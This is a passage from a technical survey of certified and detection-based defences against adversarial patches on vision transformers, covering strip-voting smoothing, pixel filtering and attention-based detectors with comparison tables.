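The added tokens also protected smaller networks, which do not have such activations, so the activations cannot explain the whole effect. Restoring the activations directly, without adding tokens, would show whether their loss causes the wrong labels.

### Dropping tokens and voting

The division into image patches can also help the defender. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, used it to speed up derandomised smoothing, a method that guarantees a label against any adversarial patch up to a given size. For an image 224 pixels wide, the procedure is as follows:

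1. Make 224 copies of the image, each showing only a vertical strip 19 pixels wide. The strips start at successive pixel columns and wrap around the edge, and the rest of each copy is blank.
2. Turn each copy into tokens, add the position vectors and drop every token whose image patch is completely blank.
3. Run the transformer on the remaining tokens to get one label per copy.
4. Count the labels as votes and return the most frequent one.
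5. Check whether its lead is too large for an adversarial patch to overturn.

An adversarial patch m pixels wide can touch at most

Δ = m + b − 1

strips of width b. In the worst case, each affected copy takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. The label is therefore certain to survive if the lead is larger than 2Δ. An adversarial patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image, can touch 50 strips, so the winner needs a lead of more than 100 votes out of 224.

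The guarantee holds whatever colours the adversarial patch contains and whatever the attacker knows. It also does not depend on how attention works, because the adversarial patch cannot affect copies of the image in which it is hidden.

Salman and colleagues compared ViTs and ResNets trained on images with only one strip visible. The last column of the table gives the time to classify 1,024 images. Wide ResNet-101-2 is a convolutional network with about 1.5 times as many parameters as ViT-Base.

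| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified, patch of 1% | Certified, patch of 2% | Certified, patch of 3% | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 15.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 63.5% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 27.9% | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 61.4% | 33.3% | 28.1% | 24.1% | 694.5 |
| ViT-Base | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5 |
| ViT-Base, every tenth strip | 68.3% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 31.4% | 3.2 |

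The ViTs had certified accuracy 10 to 13 points higher than the ResNets against adversarial patches covering 2% of the image, and they were 11 to 22 times faster because they can drop the tokens for blank image patches. A visible strip 19 pixels wide touches two or three of the 14 columns of image patches, so only 28 or 42 of the 196 tokens remain, whereas an ordinary convolutional network also processes the blank area. Image patches do not overlap, so a blank one contributes no image content, and the position vectors still record where the remaining tokens belong. Accuracy barely changed when Salman and colleagues dropped the blank tokens.

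The cause of the ViTs' lead in certified accuracy is less certain. Salman and colleagues credit global attention, which lets every layer concentrate on the visible strip. On strips alone, ViT-S was up to 12 points more accurate than ResNet-50. But the ViTs started from DeiT's weights and the ResNets from the standard public ones, so their earlier training differed. DeiT's augmentation included CutMix, which may account for part of the ViTs' lead. In tests by Bai and colleagues, CutMix greatly helped a ResNet-50 against texture patches.

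With strips 37 pixels wide, ViT-Base reached 73.2% accuracy on clean images and a certified accuracy of 38.2% against adversarial patches covering 2% of the image. An undefended ResNet-50 scored 76.1% on clean images and took 0.67 seconds, about a fifth as long as the fastest ViT-Base in the table. In the published 2022 version, Salman and colleagues added that simple adversarial patches easily break both standard ViTs and convolutional networks. The certified gains therefore come from the masking and voting, which the ViT carries out better than convolutional networks do.

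*Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* later extended the approach by training the transformer more gradually on masked images. *STRAP-ViT* lists the resulting model's certified accuracy as 41.7% against adversarial patches of 32 by 32 pixels. It lists 62.1% for PatchCleanser, which masks parts of the image in two rounds and works with any classifier, so a guarantee does not require a transformer.

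*ViP* also drops tokens to detect attacks. It removes a few image patches at a time and checks whether every version gets the same label. If they all do, and at least one version leaves out the whole adversarial patch, then the attack did not change the label. To recover the correct label of an attacked image, *ViP* drops many image patches at a time and requires a large enough majority of the versions to agree on a label, as Salman and colleagues do.

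These guarantees hold only for perturbations confined to a limited region. A faint perturbation of the whole image reaches every strip, so designs with a controlled Lipschitz constant need a different kind of proof. The guarantees also weaken quickly as the number of adversarial patches grows. Four patches, each covering 1% of the image and placed anywhere, could touch about 160 of the 224 strips, and no lead would then be large enough to guarantee the prediction.

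### Filtering before the vote

Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, tried to handle several adversarial patches by filtering the pixels before the masking and voting. Their filter replaces the colour of each pixel i with the colour z that minimises

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · ‖z − xⱼ‖

over the neighbouring pixels j, where xⱼ is a neighbour's colour. The result is a kind of median, which isolated extreme colours affect less than they affect an average. The weights wᵢⱼ favour neighbours that are close, similar in colour and, where an attention map is available, important to the network. The filter combines windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide.

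The table gives what Khanal and colleagues call robust accuracy on ImageNet, with LaVAN patches in the corners of the image.

| Adversarial patches | Filtered ViT | Smoothed ViT | Smoothed ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 1% of the image | 53.2% | 43.8% | 30.2% |
| Two, 1% each | 51.9% | 42.5% | 29.7% |
| Four, 1% each | 46.3% | 31.2% | 18.3% |
| One, 4% of the image | 36.7% | 35.3% | 20.1% |

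The filter helped most against several small adversarial patches and barely helped against one large patch. But even the small patches are about 22 pixels wide, so a 7-pixel window near a patch's centre contains only the attacker's colours. The filter can smooth a fine pattern there but cannot recover the image underneath. An attacker who knew about the filter could look for a smoother pattern, but Khanal and colleagues do not report such an attack.

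The figures are also hard to interpret. Robust accuracy is defined by a vote margin like the one in the certificate, but the filter undermines the reasoning behind it. A 7-pixel window spreads the influence of an adversarial patch by three pixels on each side, so the patch can affect more strips. If the filter uses an attention map of the whole image, the patch could affect every strip. The reported "clean" accuracy also falls from 85.1% with one small patch to 79.8% with four, so it cannot be accuracy on unaltered images.

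### Attention as a warning sign

If attacks disturb attention, a defender might use attention to detect them without repairing anything. *ViTGuard* (2024) hides part of an image, reconstructs it with a masked autoencoder (MAE), and runs the original and the reconstruction through the ViT. It flags the image as adversarial if the two versions' attention maps or class tokens differ too much. The paper sets the threshold so that 1% or 5% of clean images are flagged, and tests the method against nine attacks, including faint perturbations and adversarial patches. *PROTEGO* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) observes that ViTs attend to different regions in attacked images and uses this to motivate a trained detector. For each of six attacks, the detector would rate a random attacked image as more likely to be adversarial than a random clean one more than 95% of the time.

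These results show that attention often changes under attack, but they do not show that the change causes the wrong label. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and Buttazzo (2026) found in *Adversarial Decoys* that high attention does not reliably indicate where the adversarial region is.

High accuracy under an attack that ignores the defence can also be misleading. *STRAP-ViT* reports 70.6% robust accuracy for a pixel-level defence it uses as a comparison, local gradient smoothing. Salman and colleagues had already noted in 2021 that an attack adapted to that defence could overcome it. Their own smoothed ViT-Base scores only 39% in the same comparison, but that figure is a guaranteed minimum against every adversarial patch of the stated size.
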